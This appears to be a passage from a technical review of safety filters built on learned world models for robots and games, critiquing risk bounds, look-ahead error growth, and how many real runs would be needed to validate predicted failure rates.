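The study's result supports a link between tracking error and risk, but it doesn't support the formula, because the study doesn't estimate the formula's constants. The simulated drone has no random disturbances, so each tilt leads to a single next state, and two slightly different tilts lead to different ones. The total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is therefore 1 however close the tilts are, so no finite $L$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

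The training also did not enforce the permitted risk of 2.5%. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps per run to 0.025, while the training algorithm limited the average share of unsafe steps to 0.025. A policy could meet the training limit and still enter the forbidden region briefly on every run. The tests cannot confirm a risk of 2.5% either, because 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a risk of up to 3%.

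### How errors grow over a rollout

In Seaquest, RECREG's shield looks 30 or 50 steps ahead, and the world model receives no images during those steps to correct its predictions. Under the linear bound, the error in the estimated risk can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

None of these studies measures how the error grows as the model predicts further ahead. The errors in *When World Models Lie* are one-step errors, because a new image corrects the internal state before each prediction. Seo and colleagues report an average model error per run, which doesn't separate short predictions from long ones.

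A simplified version of the slippery car shows how different actual growth can be from the worst case. Suppose the car drives straight at an obstacle 60 cm away, moving 5 cm per step in the model and 7.5 cm in reality, without any randomness. The total variation distance is 1 after a single step, so the bound is vacuous from the start. The error in position grows by 2.5 cm per step. The error in the predicted risk follows neither pattern:

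| Steps of look-ahead | Predicted risk | True risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The real car hits the obstacle on step 8 and the imagined car on step 12. A longer look-ahead makes the predicted position less accurate but corrects the predicted risk, because it includes the imagined collision. Measuring image or position error therefore can't replace measuring the error in predicted risk directly. Researchers could measure that error from recorded runs by starting the model at recorded states, replaying the recorded actions, and comparing the predicted and actual frequencies of violations at each look-ahead length.

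### Comparing predicted and observed failure rates

None of the four studies compares a failure rate predicted by a neural world model with the rate on a real robot, so they don't show whether the models overestimate or underestimate the risk, or by how much. Such a comparison needs many real runs if failures are rare. If a model predicts a 1% risk of failure per run and the true risk is 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 real runs contain no failures. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 900 runs.

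Failures made up 43% of the training runs for the vase task, 30% for the tomato task and 12.5% for Jenga, so the classifiers had dozens or hundreds of failures to learn from. At the running example's risk of 1% per run, the 500 tomato runs would have included about five failures. Replaying recorded failures doesn't help to estimate a failure rate, because it shows only how often a filter prevents a failure that would otherwise happen.

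Most of the test conditions also resembled the training data. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. The slippery zone and the delayed images were harder tests, but they produced visible prediction errors before the accident, which gave the filter time to react. The filter would not have that time if the first prediction error came with the accident itself, as when a bridge that looks sound collapses on the first crossing.

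Wang and colleagues point out that evidence from a simulated evaluation depends on how independent the simulator is of the system it evaluates. In the neural filters described here, the backup policy learns inside the same world model that supplies the risk estimate or safety value. If the model leaves out a danger, the filter may fail to intervene, and the backup policy will not have learned to avoid it.
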